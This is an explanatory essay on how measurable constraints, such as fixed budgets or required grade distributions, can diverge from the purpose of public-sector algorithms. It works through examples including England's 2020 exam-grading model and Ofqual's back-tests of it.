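# Proxy objectives imposed as constraints in public-sector algorithms, and the tests that show when they depart from the purpose

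## Objectives, constraints and proxies, and what it means to test a specification

Public bodies use algorithms to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, which patient gets the next donated organ, what grade a student leaves school with and which claims to investigate. These algorithms include points tables and spreadsheet formulas as well as machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used little more than an average to raise debts against welfare recipients.

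Each system has a purpose, which is the outcome that the responsible officials intend or the law they act under requires. The purpose is usually something like fairness or need, which no computer can calculate directly, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Officials often also require the output to satisfy a measurable condition, for instance that this year's results resemble last year's. There is usually a decent reason for the condition. But when it conflicts with the purpose, in some years or for some people, the algorithm still satisfies the condition and serves the purpose only as far as the condition allows.

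Disputes of this sort have arisen over the grades England calculated after cancelling its 2020 exams because of the pandemic, Robodebt, the UK's allocation of donated livers, and welfare fraud scoring in Amsterdam and at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Not all of them are proven cases, and telling which are requires a few ideas from the economics of constrained choice and from software testing.

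### The general form

Suppose a government has a fixed budget for a welfare programme and wants it to go to the people who would gain most. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, writes the problem like this:

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; E[\Gamma \cdot g(X)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[R \cdot g(X)] \le k$$

Here $X$ is what the agency knows about a person, and $g$ is the eligibility rule, which outputs 1 for "eligible" and 0 for "not eligible". $\Gamma$ is how much the person would benefit, $R$ is how much the person would cost, $E$ is the average over the population, and $k$ is the budget per head. The part before "subject to" is the objective, which the algorithm maximizes. The part after it is the constraint, which the output must satisfy even if that lowers the objective.

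$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of rules that policymakers are willing to consider, and it restricts the answer just as the budget does. If they will consider only income thresholds, no amount of data will produce a rule that accounts for family size.

Many problems unrelated to budgets take the same form. One of Sun's examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. The objective is to stay as close as possible to the COMPAS prediction, and the constraint limits how much more often the rule wrongly marks Black defendants as high risk than white defendants. The objective here is itself a proxy, because agreeing with COMPAS is not the purpose of a court.

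The algorithm treats the two halves of the formula differently. It trades some benefits for others, but it will give up any amount of benefit to avoid exceeding $k$ even slightly. Two terms describe how much this matters in a given case. A constraint is binding if the algorithm would have chosen differently without it. For example, a cap of a hundred awards does not bind when sixty people qualify. The shadow price of a constraint is how much the objective would improve if officials loosened the constraint by one unit. If $V(k)$ is the best value the objective can reach under a limit of $k$, the shadow price is $V(k+1) - V(k)$, which is zero when the constraint does not bind.

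### Ten applicants

In an invented example, ten people apply for an award and six are eligible, but the budget covers at most four awards. The agency's objective is to make as many correct decisions as possible, and it has a perfect predictor of eligibility.

It still refuses two of the six eligible people, because there are only four awards. A fifth award would remove one of those errors, so the shadow price of the cap is one error per award.

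| Most awards allowed | Fewest possible errors | Errors removed by one more award |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the four awards were handed out by lottery, on average 2.4 of them would reach eligible people. That would leave 1.6 wrong awards and 3.6 wrong refusals, or 5.2 errors in all. Prediction can reduce the errors from 5.2 to 2 but no further, so a team that tries to remove the last two by improving the predictor is working on the wrong problem. An auditor who reviews only the awards might miss this, because all four went to eligible people.

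Suppose instead that officials require exactly six awards this year, for consistency with last year, when six of the ten applicants were eligible. This year only four people are eligible, so the perfect predictor has to give awards to those four and to two ineligible people. Loosening the rule now means permitting fewer awards, and permitting five would remove one error, so the shadow price is again one. This time an auditor who looks only at the refusals finds no errors, and a chart comparing the number of awards with last year's shows a perfect match. In general, if $e$ people are eligible and the rule requires exactly $k$ awards, even a perfect predictor makes $|e-k|$ errors.

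"About six in ten applicants qualify" may have been a true and useful observation about earlier years. Once it becomes a requirement on this year's output, the algorithm will classify about six in ten applicants as qualifying, whether or not that many still do.

If constraints are tight enough, the objective has almost no effect on the decisions. There are 1,024 ways to approve or reject ten applicants for an award. If officials require exactly five awards, 252 remain. If the applicants come from five districts, two from each, and every district must get one award, 32 remain. If each district's award must also go to whoever applied first, only one remains. The designers could then set the objective to need, merit or alphabetical order and the same five people would get the awards. This suggests a simple test for any constrained system: if replacing the objective with an absurd one changes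 hardly any decisions, the constraints are determining them.

A binding constraint can be reasonable, because money does run out and a legislature may knowingly decide to pay for only four awards. The question is whether the people who imposed the limit knew how much benefit it would forgo, and whether they meant it to be absolute. Sun's paper is relevant to the second point. It offers two ways to choose an eligibility rule when officials can only estimate a programme's costs. One treats the budget as a hard limit and picks the most beneficial rule that will very probably stay within it. The other may exceed the budget, but only where the extra benefit justifies the cost of overspending.

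Sun applied both to data from Oregon's 2008 experiment with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and let the income threshold vary with the number of children in a household. Under the hard limit, eligibility fell below its existing level, because medical costs vary so much between households that it is hard to be sure of staying within budget. When overspending was allowed but costly, eligibility rose above the existing level for many households, especially those with children. The data and the aim were the same both times, and only the treatment of overspending differed. The second result depends on the money value placed on better health, so it does not prove that Oregon should have spent more. Sun also proves that when costs are uncertain, no statistical method can guarantee for every possible population both that it stays within budget and that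 it does at least as well as the best affordable rule, which means somebody has to choose between the two guarantees.

### Gamed targets and imposed constraints

Goodhart's law is a well-known account of how proxies go wrong. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that around 1970 he and his colleagues found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending, since if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control money growth. The new regime began in 1971. By 1973 broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch, was growing far faster than the relationship predicted, while the relationship for a narrower measure held up well.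 Other developed countries had similar trouble in those years, almost always with the measure their central bank had chosen. Goodhart stated the law as a joke in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, which he reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*. As Goodhart (2006) words it, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Critics at the time blamed the breakdown on loose monetary policy. Goodhart attributed it largely to competition between banks, which, once free of the controls, raised interest on deposits so much that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed.

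Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity the law describes is real, not a fluke in the data, but depends heavily on the institutions operating when the figures were collected.

A proxy that officials write into an algorithm as a constraint can fail even if nobody responds to it. The ten applicants in the example could not have gamed the rule, and the two wrong awards followed from its arithmetic on the first day. In Goodhart's story, the proxy fails because people respond to it. The banks changed what they offered, and the borrowers followed. A school that drills its pupils for a league table is also responding to a proxy.

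Gaming takes time and tends to show up as a growing gap between the proxy and other measures of the same thing, so it can be found by monitoring. When the algorithm always satisfies a flawed constraint, monitoring the constrained quantity won't reveal the problem. But the constraint's consequences follow from the written rule, so a person can often work them out by hand before the system handles any cases. Both failures come from assuming that a relationship found in old data will hold in new circumstances, and a system can have both at once.

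### Faults in the code, the rule and the purpose

When a constrained system produces a bad result, the fault may lie in the code, in the rule the code implements, or in the purpose behind the rule.

If the rule says that the four applicants in greatest need get the awards, and a programmer sorts the list the wrong way round, verification is the check that should catch the error. Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, part of the UK government's guidance for its own projects, defines verification as making sure that a solution is complete, accurate and reliable and "matches its design specification". A specification is the written statement of what a system must do, including its objective and its constraints. It has to be definite enough for someone to check the system against it, but often it isn't. In *Software Engineering*, Boehm (1979) cited another engineer's 1961 warning about requirements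 like "the program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic", which no one can ever show that a program meets. Boehm then looked through fifty term papers that his students had written about recent software projects and found that the problem persisted. One student complained of a specification full of phrases like "appropriate response".

The rule can be at fault even though the code follows it exactly. If the law entitles every eligible person to an award and nobody else, then "exactly six awards" is a bad rule in any year when the number of eligible people is not six. Verification will not find this, and more verification won't either: the specification demands six awards, the system makes six, and the test passes. A system that meets its specification and defeats its purpose in this way is a case of divergence. The check that can find it is validation, which asks whether the specification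 serves the purpose. Government Project Delivery's *Verification and validation* describes it as ensuring that a solution meets the needs of the business, even if those needs have changed since the original design. Engineers sometimes put the difference as two questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product? (They don't use the words consistently. Some definitions count a check against the written software requirements as validation, which would let the six-award rule through.)

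Boehm describes a team in industry that built an order-processing system from the top down. The programming was beautiful, but the team had not put enough effort into defining what belonged at the top, and the finished system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the cumbersome manual process it replaced.

Under the government guidance, both checks should take place while requirements are being gathered, so that the requirements reflect what is wanted, as well as near the end, when people traditionally expect to try out a finished system. Boehm's practical reason for not waiting is that once a system is in use, however inappropriate it is, the people who work with it develop their own ways of compensating for its deficiencies, and the organisation becomes hard to change.

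Testers can't validate a rule if no one has settled its purpose. Suppose officials have not decided whether the award is for the people in greatest need or for those who would gain most from it, who are often different people. No statistical method can determine which purpose is the right one, so the officials have to decide. They can then record their decision in a signed-off specification or an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

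This seems to be common in government. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months with a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, studying four algorithms that its staff used every day. They argue that it is hard to say what a successful intervention would be, because public-sector outcomes, such as a family's need for services or a defendant's risk of reoffending, are poorly and inconsistently defined, and a person's circumstances can stabilise and deteriorate several times. Even settled requirements can change: Boehm reports that at one large IBM software centre, a quarter of the average project's requirements changed during development. A measurable condition is attractive in these circumstances because it is at least definite, but it can become the purpose without anyone deciding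 that it should.

### Who knows the right answer?

Any test needs a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The paper compares real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer but which it says is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

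The six-award rule is a poor oracle. It is not sound, because it accepts six awards to the wrong six people. It is also not complete, because in the year with four eligible applicants it rejects the only entirely correct output.

For many public decisions, nobody can observe the right answer, which is a deeper problem than a badly chosen check. Sun defines the benefit of a programme to a person as the difference between how that person fares with it and without it. The agency can see what became of the people it helped and, if it follows up, the people it refused, but it can never see both outcomes for the same person. Similarly, nobody can know what a student would have scored in an exam that did not take place.

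Testers have substitutes for a known right answer, but each has a weakness in this setting. The most studied is the specification itself. Of 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 concern oracles that judge a system against a formal specification. This is verification, and any fault in the rule carries over into the test. A tester can also compare a new system with the previous version, which works if the old one was right. Metamorphic tests check how an output should change when an input changes. They don't require the right answer to any single case, but someone still has to know what change to expect. Some faults, such as crashes, are obvious without any specification, but an unfair refusal gives no such sign. Only 56 of the publications deal with the lack of an automated oracle. Barr and colleagues write that when there are no alternatives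 left, the final source is a human being, who may know about unwritten expectations and norms.

Specification testing involves that human being early. It means working out what a specification implies for concrete cases and checking whether those results are the ones intended. For the awards scheme, one would invent ten applicants, stipulate which of them are eligible, assume that the predictor makes no mistakes, apply the rule by hand and show the officials who gets an award. Because the predictor is assumed to be perfect, any remaining error must come from the rule. The oracle problem also largely goes away, because the tester has already decided who qualifies, which may be impossible to determine for real applicants.

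The method needs no code or data, so officials can use it before they commission anything. It depends on someone thinking of the awkward year, the one with four eligible people instead of six, and on the officials agreeing about what they see. Disagreement is a sign that they have not settled the purpose. The method also cannot show how often such a year will occur, which does require data.

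## How England's 2020 exam grades were calculated

Students in England usually take GCSE exams at 16 and, if they stay on for an academic course, A levels at 18. Universities choose applicants largely by their A level grades, which run from A* to E, with U ("ungraded") for a fail. Four exam boards set and mark the papers, and the regulator, Ofqual, has a legal objective of keeping the standard of each grade steady over time.

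On 18 March 2020 the Secretary of State for Education cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and promised students grades anyway. A level alone required 718,276 grades for 274,567 students. Recent reforms had moved the exams to the end of each course, so there were no earlier exam marks in the same subject to base grades on. The fullest account of how the grades were calculated is Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published with the A level results.

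### The instruction and the five aims

On 31 March the Secretary of State sent Ofqual a formal direction. As quoted by Ofqual, it required the regulator to ensure, "as far as is possible", that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". The approach also had to be standardised across schools.

Ofqual then consulted on what the calculation should achieve and confirmed five aims:

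1. to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved if they had completed their assessments;
2. to treat as many students as possible in the same way, within and across subjects;
3. to protect students, so far as possible, from systematic advantage or disadvantage, whatever their social background or protected characteristics;
4. to use a method that the exam boards could deliver consistently and on time, and that Ofqual could oversee;
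5. to use a method that was transparent and easy to explain, wherever possible.

The list does not include a grade distribution similar to the previous year's. Ofqual raises that later, when discussing how generous to be. Any method would give some students the wrong grade, and Ofqual thought that marking many of them too low would do far more harm than marking them too high, because the grades were meant to let students move on to university or work. Ofqual weighed this argument for leniency against the Secretary of State's direction and several risks: people might stop believing in the 2020 grades, universities and employers might misread them, students from 2019 and 2021 might lose out when competing with the 2020 group, and university admissions might struggle without stable results. It decided to keep overall results broadly in line with earlier years and to give students the benefit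 of the doubt where the design allowed.

So the distribution requirement limited how far Ofqual could pursue its own aims. The limit was reasonable for the country as a whole, because exam boards already use statistical predictions to set grade boundaries in a normal year, and national results would probably have looked much like those of 2019 if the exams had gone ahead. But a national distribution doesn't determine which students get which grades. The requirement that each school repeat its own past results came from the model Ofqual chose, not from the quoted words. Ofqual chose that model because of what it thought of teachers' predictions.

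### What schools sent in

Ofqual asked every school and college for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students within each grade. At least two teachers had to sign off the judgements, and the head had to declare that they were correct. Schools submitted more than five million grades and rank positions in early June.

Ofqual expected teachers' grades to be too high. In earlier research, teachers' estimates had been right about half the time, too high in about a third of cases and too low in a sixth. One exam board's records for GCSE English in 2011 show that 65% of students got a C or better, but 77% would have done so if they had received their teachers' estimates. There was also no time to train teachers to a common standard, so students at schools that graded strictly could have lost out to students at schools that graded generously.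 Ofqual describes preventing this as the key purpose of standardisation, ahead of keeping the national totals down.

When Ofqual interviewed teachers afterwards, almost all said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a "good day", although they knew that every year some students have a bad one. Such predictions are bound to be too high in total. But even a teacher who judges every student perfectly can submit a set of grades that is too high. If ten students each have a 60% chance of a B, a 30% chance of a C and a 10% chance of an A, the most likely grade for each is a B, so the teacher should submit ten Bs. An exam would, on average, produce one A, six Bs and three Cs. Ten Bs would meet Ofqual's first aim, but the Secretary of State's direction required the mixture, so the two conflicted to some extent whichever model was chosen, even if nobody made a mistake.

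Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their students more than the grades teachers gave them. People are better at comparing two students than at judging one against an abstract standard, and a teacher who grades everyone one grade too high may still rank them correctly. Ofqual therefore looked for a method that would take the order of the students from their teachers and the number of students getting each grade from statistics. After testing several methods on earlier years' data, it chose the Direct Centre Performance model ("centre" is Ofqual's word for a school or college).

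### From past results to predicted grades

The exam boards calculated grades separately for each subject in each school. For most A levels, they pooled the school's results from 2017, 2018 and 2019 and worked out what share of students had reached each grade or better. In Ofqual's worked example, 38 of the school's 89 students over the three years, or 42.7%, got a B or better.

The boards then had to allow for 2020 students being stronger or weaker than earlier ones, as measured by average GCSE results. Using national data, they divided past students into ten bands by GCSE average and recorded how each band had done in the subject. In the example, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, against 1.1% of the bottom band. The boards applied these national rates to the school's past students and then to its 2020 students. The difference between the two predictions was the change they expected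 in the school's results because its intake had changed.

For each grade, the formula is:

$$P = (1 - r)C + r(C + q - p)$$

- $P$ is the share of the school's 2020 students predicted to get that grade or better.
- $C$ is the share of its past students who did get that grade or better.
- $p$ is the share of its past students who would have done so at the national rates.
- $q$ is the share of its 2020 students who would do so at the national rates.
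- $r$ is the proportion of students whose GCSE records the boards could find. They worked it out for the past students and for the 2020 students and used the lower figure.

The purpose of $r$ is to shrink the adjustment when many GCSE records are missing. Multiplying out the brackets gives a simpler version:

$$P = C + r(q - p)$$

At grade B in Ofqual's example, $C$ is 42.7%, $r$ is 0.89, $q$ is 43.7% and $p$ is 38.3%. The 2020 students had better GCSE results than their predecessors, so $q$ is 5.4 percentage points higher than $p$, and the predicted share rises from 42.7% to 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%.

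A student's place in the ranking was the only part of the calculation specific to that student. The formula did not include the teachers' predicted grades. The exam boards used those only to combine the rankings into one, placing everyone with a predicted A above everyone with a predicted B. If the teachers of a large class had lowered every prediction by one grade and kept the same order, the results would not have changed. Ofqual saw this as a strength, because no school could gain by predicting higher grades. A student's own GCSE results had no direct effect either, since the boards used them only to describe the group.

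When the intake has not changed, $q$ equals $p$ and the school gets its average results from the past three years. Ofqual considered projecting trends forward, so that an improving school would get better grades, but decided against it because such trends rarely last. In an analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason not to extrapolate, but it meant that students at a school that really had improved were still graded on its earlier results.

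FFT Education Datalab (2020), a research group that works with school data, raised another objection. Some schools consistently get better A level results than others from students with similar GCSEs. The adjustment uses national rates, which ignore this difference, so the group concluded that the adjustment would lower grades at these schools. That doesn't follow in general, because a school's record is already in $C$, and the adjustment is zero if the intake is unchanged. The national rates can make the adjustment too large or too small only when the intake changes.

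### A class of 20

A hypothetical school enters 20 students for a subject every year. The second column below shows the grades its 60 students got over the past three years. The fourth column shows what the 2020 class gets if its GCSE results are like those of earlier classes. The last two columns are for a stronger class, for which $r$ is 0.9 and the national rates predict an improvement ($q - p$) of 3, 6, 8, 7, 4 and 1 percentage points at grades A* to E.

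| Grade | Past students | Past share at this grade or better | 2020 grades, similar class | Predicted share at this grade or better, stronger class | 2020 grades, stronger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3 | 5% | 1 | 7.7% | 2 |
| A | 9 | 20% | 3 | 25.4% | 3 |
| B | 18 | 50% | 6 | 57.2% | 6 |
| C | 15 | 75% | 5 | 81.3% | 5 |
| D | 9 | 90% | 3 | 93.6% | 3 |
| E | 3 | 95% | 1 | 95.9% | 0 |
| U | 3 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

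The exam boards fill in these grades from the top of the ranking down. If 5% of past students failed, one student in a class of 20 has to fail. Whoever is ranked last therefore gets a U, even if the teachers predicted a C for that student or think nobody in the class is in danger of failing.

In the stronger class, the last student still gets a U even though the predicted share of fails has dropped to 4.1%, which is less than one student. The student immediately above gets a D, and nobody gets an E. This comes from the rounding rule in Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* (2020), which the exam boards had to follow. Each student in a class of 20 takes up 5% of the distribution, and the grade depends on where the middle of that 5% falls. For the last student the middle is at 97.5%, so that student fails if the predicted share of fails is more than 2.5%, or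 half a student.

By the same rule, the top-ranked student in a class of 20 gets an A* only if the predicted A* share is at least 2.5%. At a school with no A* in the previous three years, that whole share must come from the adjustment for GCSE results, however good the student is.

FFT Education Datalab published figures from an unnamed school where 27 students took the subject in 2020. Nobody there had got a U in it between 2017 and 2019. The predicted share of Us for 2020 was 2.30%, apparently because that year's students had weaker GCSEs. This was more than half a student out of 27 (1.85%), so one student got a U.

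Whether a U was the student's most likely grade, as the first aim required, depends on how the risk of failing was spread across the class. A share of 2.30% amounts to 0.62 of a student. If all the risk fell on the student ranked last, that student had a 62% chance of failing, and a U was the most likely grade. If it was spread evenly, each student had a 2.3% chance of failing, nobody's most likely grade was a U, and there was a 53% chance that the whole class would pass. Real classes are somewhere in between, since students near the bottom are more likely to fail but exams don't go exactly as teachers expect. The accuracy of the rounding rule therefore depends on how well the ranking predicts who would have failed.

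### The national adjustment

Once every school had its provisional grades, the national total for a subject could still be too high or too low. In subjects where more than 500 students had usable GCSE records, the boards therefore made a second adjustment. Its target was a national prediction for the subject, which they worked out from the 2020 students' GCSE results and the relationship between GCSE and A level results in recent years. (This is why "last year's distribution" is only a rough description. A stronger national cohort would have had a higher target.)

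To move the total, the boards had to know which students were closest to a boundary. With no exam there were no marks, so they invented some. On the A level scale each grade covers 100 marks, with an E starting at 100, a B at 400 and an A* at 600. A student's "imputed mark" is:

$$X = 100 \times \left(k + \frac{P_k - (\rho - 0.5)/n}{P_k - P_{k+1}}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the student's provisional grade as a number, from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*, $\rho$ is the student's rank and $n$ is the class size. $P_k$ is the school's predicted share of students at grade $k$ or better, and $P_{k+1}$ is the same share for the next grade up. The fraction measures how far the student is above the bottom of the grade.

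In the stronger class of 20, 57.2% are predicted to get a B or better. That is 11.44 students, so the twelfth student narrowly misses a B and gets a provisional C. The formula gives this student 398.8 marks, and a B begins at 400. The eleventh student, who has a provisional B, gets 414.8.

For each subject, the boards then ranked the students with GCSE records from all schools in one national list by imputed mark. They set the real boundary for each grade, or "cut-score", at the mark where the share of students above it came closest to the national prediction. If the cut-score for a B was 398, the twelfth student would move up to a B, and if it was 415, the eleventh would drop to a C.

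In a normal year this stage works in a similar way, but senior examiners look at students' work before they recommend the boundaries. In 2020 there was no work to look at, so nothing at this stage could have shown whether students had learned more than their GCSEs suggested.

### Small classes

The past results of a handful of students are a poor guide to anything, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size by a kind of average, the harmonic mean, of the number of students in 2020 and the total number in the past data:

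$$H = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{2020}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{past}}\right)^{-1}$$

If $H$ was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the exam boards used only the statistical model. In between, they blended the two distributions, giving the teachers' grades a weight of $(15 - H)/10$.

The thresholds correspond to class sizes smaller than $H$, because $n_{past}$ usually covers three years. For a school that enters the same number of students every year, $H$ is one and a half times the class size. A class of three or fewer therefore kept its teachers' grades, a class of four to nine got a blend of the teachers' and the model's grades, and a class of ten or more got the model's grades. Teachers' grades also stood where a school had no past results in a subject, and in subjects with fewer than 100 students nationally.

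Ofqual knew that this would favour small classes, because teachers' grades were likely to be generous. It could have kept the national total on target by grading larger classes more harshly, but it thought that unfair and let the total rise. Ofqual was thus willing to exceed the required distribution nationally for the sake of students in small classes, but a school with a large class could exceed its own predicted distribution only as far as the national cut-scores allowed.

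The effect on some subjects was large. In German, only 2.1% of schools had classes big enough for the model alone to decide the grades, and the share of students with an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above the national prediction. In music it was 17.5 points above, and in Latin 19.7. In mathematics, where the model alone decided the grades at 70.9% of schools, it was 0.4 points above. Ofqual describes this pattern as a sign of the approach "operating as intended". The approach did operate as specified, but the pattern is harder to reconcile with the second aim, which was to treat students alike across subjects.

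The rule could also treat the same student differently in two subjects. Many students who take further mathematics, a separate and harder A level with smaller classes, take ordinary mathematics at the same time. In 2019, 73.3% of those who took both got a higher grade in ordinary mathematics, and 0.2% got a higher grade in further mathematics. In 2020, the figures were 57.4% and 3.1%.

Independent schools tend to have smaller A level classes than sixth-form colleges, so one would expect the rule to help them more. The results by type of school fit this:

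| Type of school | A or better, 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change, 2019 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

These figures don't show how much of the gap the rule caused, because Ofqual does not break them down by class size. Year-to-year changes also vary by type of school in normal times, and results at independent schools had fallen the most in 2019, so some of their gain may have been a recovery. At grade C and above, comprehensives gained slightly more than independent schools (2.5 points against 2.3), though independent schools were already close to 90% and had less room to rise. The colleges gained only 0.3 points on that measure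 too. At grade A and above, the colleges' results were lower than in 2018.

### The August results

The exam boards issued the A level grades on 13 August, and the government abandoned them four days later. The table shows the share of grades in England at or above each level.

| Grade | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
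| A | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| D | 90.8% | 96.4% | 92.3% |
| E | 97.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

Ofqual had good reason to doubt the teachers' grades as a whole. They would have raised the share of grades at A or better by 12.5 percentage points in one year, compared with a change of one point the year before. The calculated grades raised it by 2.4 points, which was still more than usual. Ofqual attributes this rise to its treatment of small classes and to other decisions that gave students the benefit of the doubt.

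The exam boards lowered 39.1% of the A level grades that teachers had submitted, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. They lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. In its summary, Ofqual said that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. That is correct, but it includes the 35.6% of all grades that were lowered by one, a difference that can lose a student a university place.

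The national totals give a rough estimate of how much of this was due to the distribution requirement and how much to the model. From the teachers' grades to the calculated grades, the share at A* fell by 5.0 percentage points, the share at A or better by 10.1, and the shares at B, C, D and E or better by 11.1, 9.0, 4.1 and 1.5. These falls add up to about 41 points, so for every 100 grades the boards had to make about 41 more one-grade reductions than one-grade increases. Any other method that started from the same teachers' grades and produced the same national totals would have required the same net reduction, whether it used past results, mock exams or a lottery. The model and the small-class rule determined which students lost the grades. Someone who thought too many grades had gone down was therefore objecting mainly to the requirement on national results, while a student who lost a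 grade because of earlier students' results at the same school was objecting to the model.

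## Why the tests of the 2020 exam model did not stop it

Before releasing its model, Ofqual worked with the exam boards in April and May 2020 to test eleven candidate models on past results. Ofqual then checked the two it preferred for bias against disadvantaged students. It also consulted the public and briefed a minister every week. The tests produced a fairly good estimate of how many students would get the wrong grade. But Ofqual published no test that traced an individual student through the model to check whether the grade made sense.

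### The back-test on 2019 results

A back-test runs a model on past data and compares its output with what happened. Ofqual predicted every student's 2019 grade from earlier years' results and compared the predictions with the actual grades. For A levels it used three years of earlier data, as it would in 2020. It did not use the 2019 results to make the predictions, because that would have made the model look better than it was.

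| A level subject | Students | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Physics | 36,025 | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| German | 2,857 | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

Ofqual's summary reports that in 51 of 55 A levels, more than 90% of students got a prediction within one grade of their real result. That count excludes schools with fewer than ten students in the subject, which was reasonable because Ofqual planned to treat small classes differently. With every school included, only 41 subjects were above 90%, according to the figures in Ofqual's annex.

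"Within one grade" is also an easy standard to meet when there are only seven grades. Going by the national results for 2019, someone who predicted a B for every student in England would have been within one grade 68% of the time.

The model did far better than that, but the share of exactly right grades is more informative. Weighted by the number of students in each subject, 61% of the model's A level grades were exactly right, about 36% were off by one grade and about 3% were off by two or more. That makes roughly 287,000 wrong grades out of 733,000. (This 39% error rate matches the 39.1% of teachers' grades that the exam boards lowered in 2020 only by coincidence.) For the 22 GCSEs that Ofqual could test, the model got 63% of grades exactly right.

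Many students take three A levels. If errors in different subjects were independent, only about 23% of these students would have received three correct grades. A student with one wrong grade was probably more likely to have another, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

Ofqual argued that this accuracy was broadly comparable with a normal year's. It cited research on how often an examiner's marking leads to the grade a senior examiner would have given, a rate that also varies a lot between subjects. The comparison has some merit, because the 2019 grades themselves contain marking errors, so the model did not cause every mismatch. But a marking error concerns the student's own work, which the student can ask to have reviewed. Students whose grades were wrong because of their school's past results had no such work to review.

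The back-test also gave the model information that it would not have in 2020. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their marks in that year's exams. The test therefore assumed that teachers would rank their students exactly as the exams would have. Ofqual's description of the method says the only limitation is that students with equal marks were tied, although its summary does say that the results assume correct rankings.

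Small ranking errors can give many students the wrong grade. The class of 20 from the previous section had one A*, three As, six Bs, five Cs, three Ds, one E and one U. If the model predicts this distribution perfectly but the teachers swap each pair of neighbours (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), nobody is more than one place out, and the correlation between the teachers' ranking and the true one is 0.985. Six of the 20 students still get the wrong grade, because three of the swapped pairs straddle a grade boundary.

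Real teachers rank students less accurately than this. The chief regulator's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) describes a paper, discussed by Ofqual's advisers in April 2020, that cited correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' rankings and students' actual performance. Ofqual could have estimated, without new data, how much such errors would worsen the results by slightly shuffling the 2019 rankings and rerunning the test.

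The need for a back-test also affected which models Ofqual would consider. All eleven candidates predicted a school's results from past data, and none used teachers' grades for this. Ofqual had no comparable teachers' grades from earlier years, so it could not have back-tested a model that relied on them, and it counted this against such models. This preference is defensible, but it means the back-test could show only that the chosen model was good among models that predict a school's results from past data.

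Ofqual rejected a slightly more accurate variant of the model because the variant's errors were more closely related to the kinds of students a school had. The variant put less weight on past results where a school had few past students. It was more accurate in all eight subjects for which Ofqual published a full comparison, by between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points.

### Would the gaps between groups widen?

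According to the Department for Education's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), ministers and officials worried in March 2020 mainly that teachers' predictions might be unfair to some students, including disadvantaged students and some ethnic minorities. They were less concerned about the risk of using a model.

Ofqual also checked the model for this kind of unfairness. It tested whether the errors in the 2019 predictions for five GCSEs and three A levels were related to school characteristics such as the proportions of girls, students eligible for free school meals and students with special educational needs. The relationships were weak. In GCSE English language, the proportion of girls had the largest effect. It led the model to underestimate the share of students reaching grade 4 by more than one percentage point only at the roughly 8% of schools where the proportion of girls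 was at least 12.5 points above average. The largest effect in the other subjects was in GCSE history, where a ten-point rise in the share of white students eligible for free school meals went with an overestimate of 1.6 points.

Ofqual compared the gaps between groups in the 2020 grades with those in earlier years, allowing for students' earlier results. In A level mathematics, students from highly deprived areas got 0.05 of a grade less than similar students from the least deprived areas, compared with 0.09 in 2019. Boys were 0.34 of a grade ahead of similar girls, down from 0.51 in 2019 but almost the same as in 2018. Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

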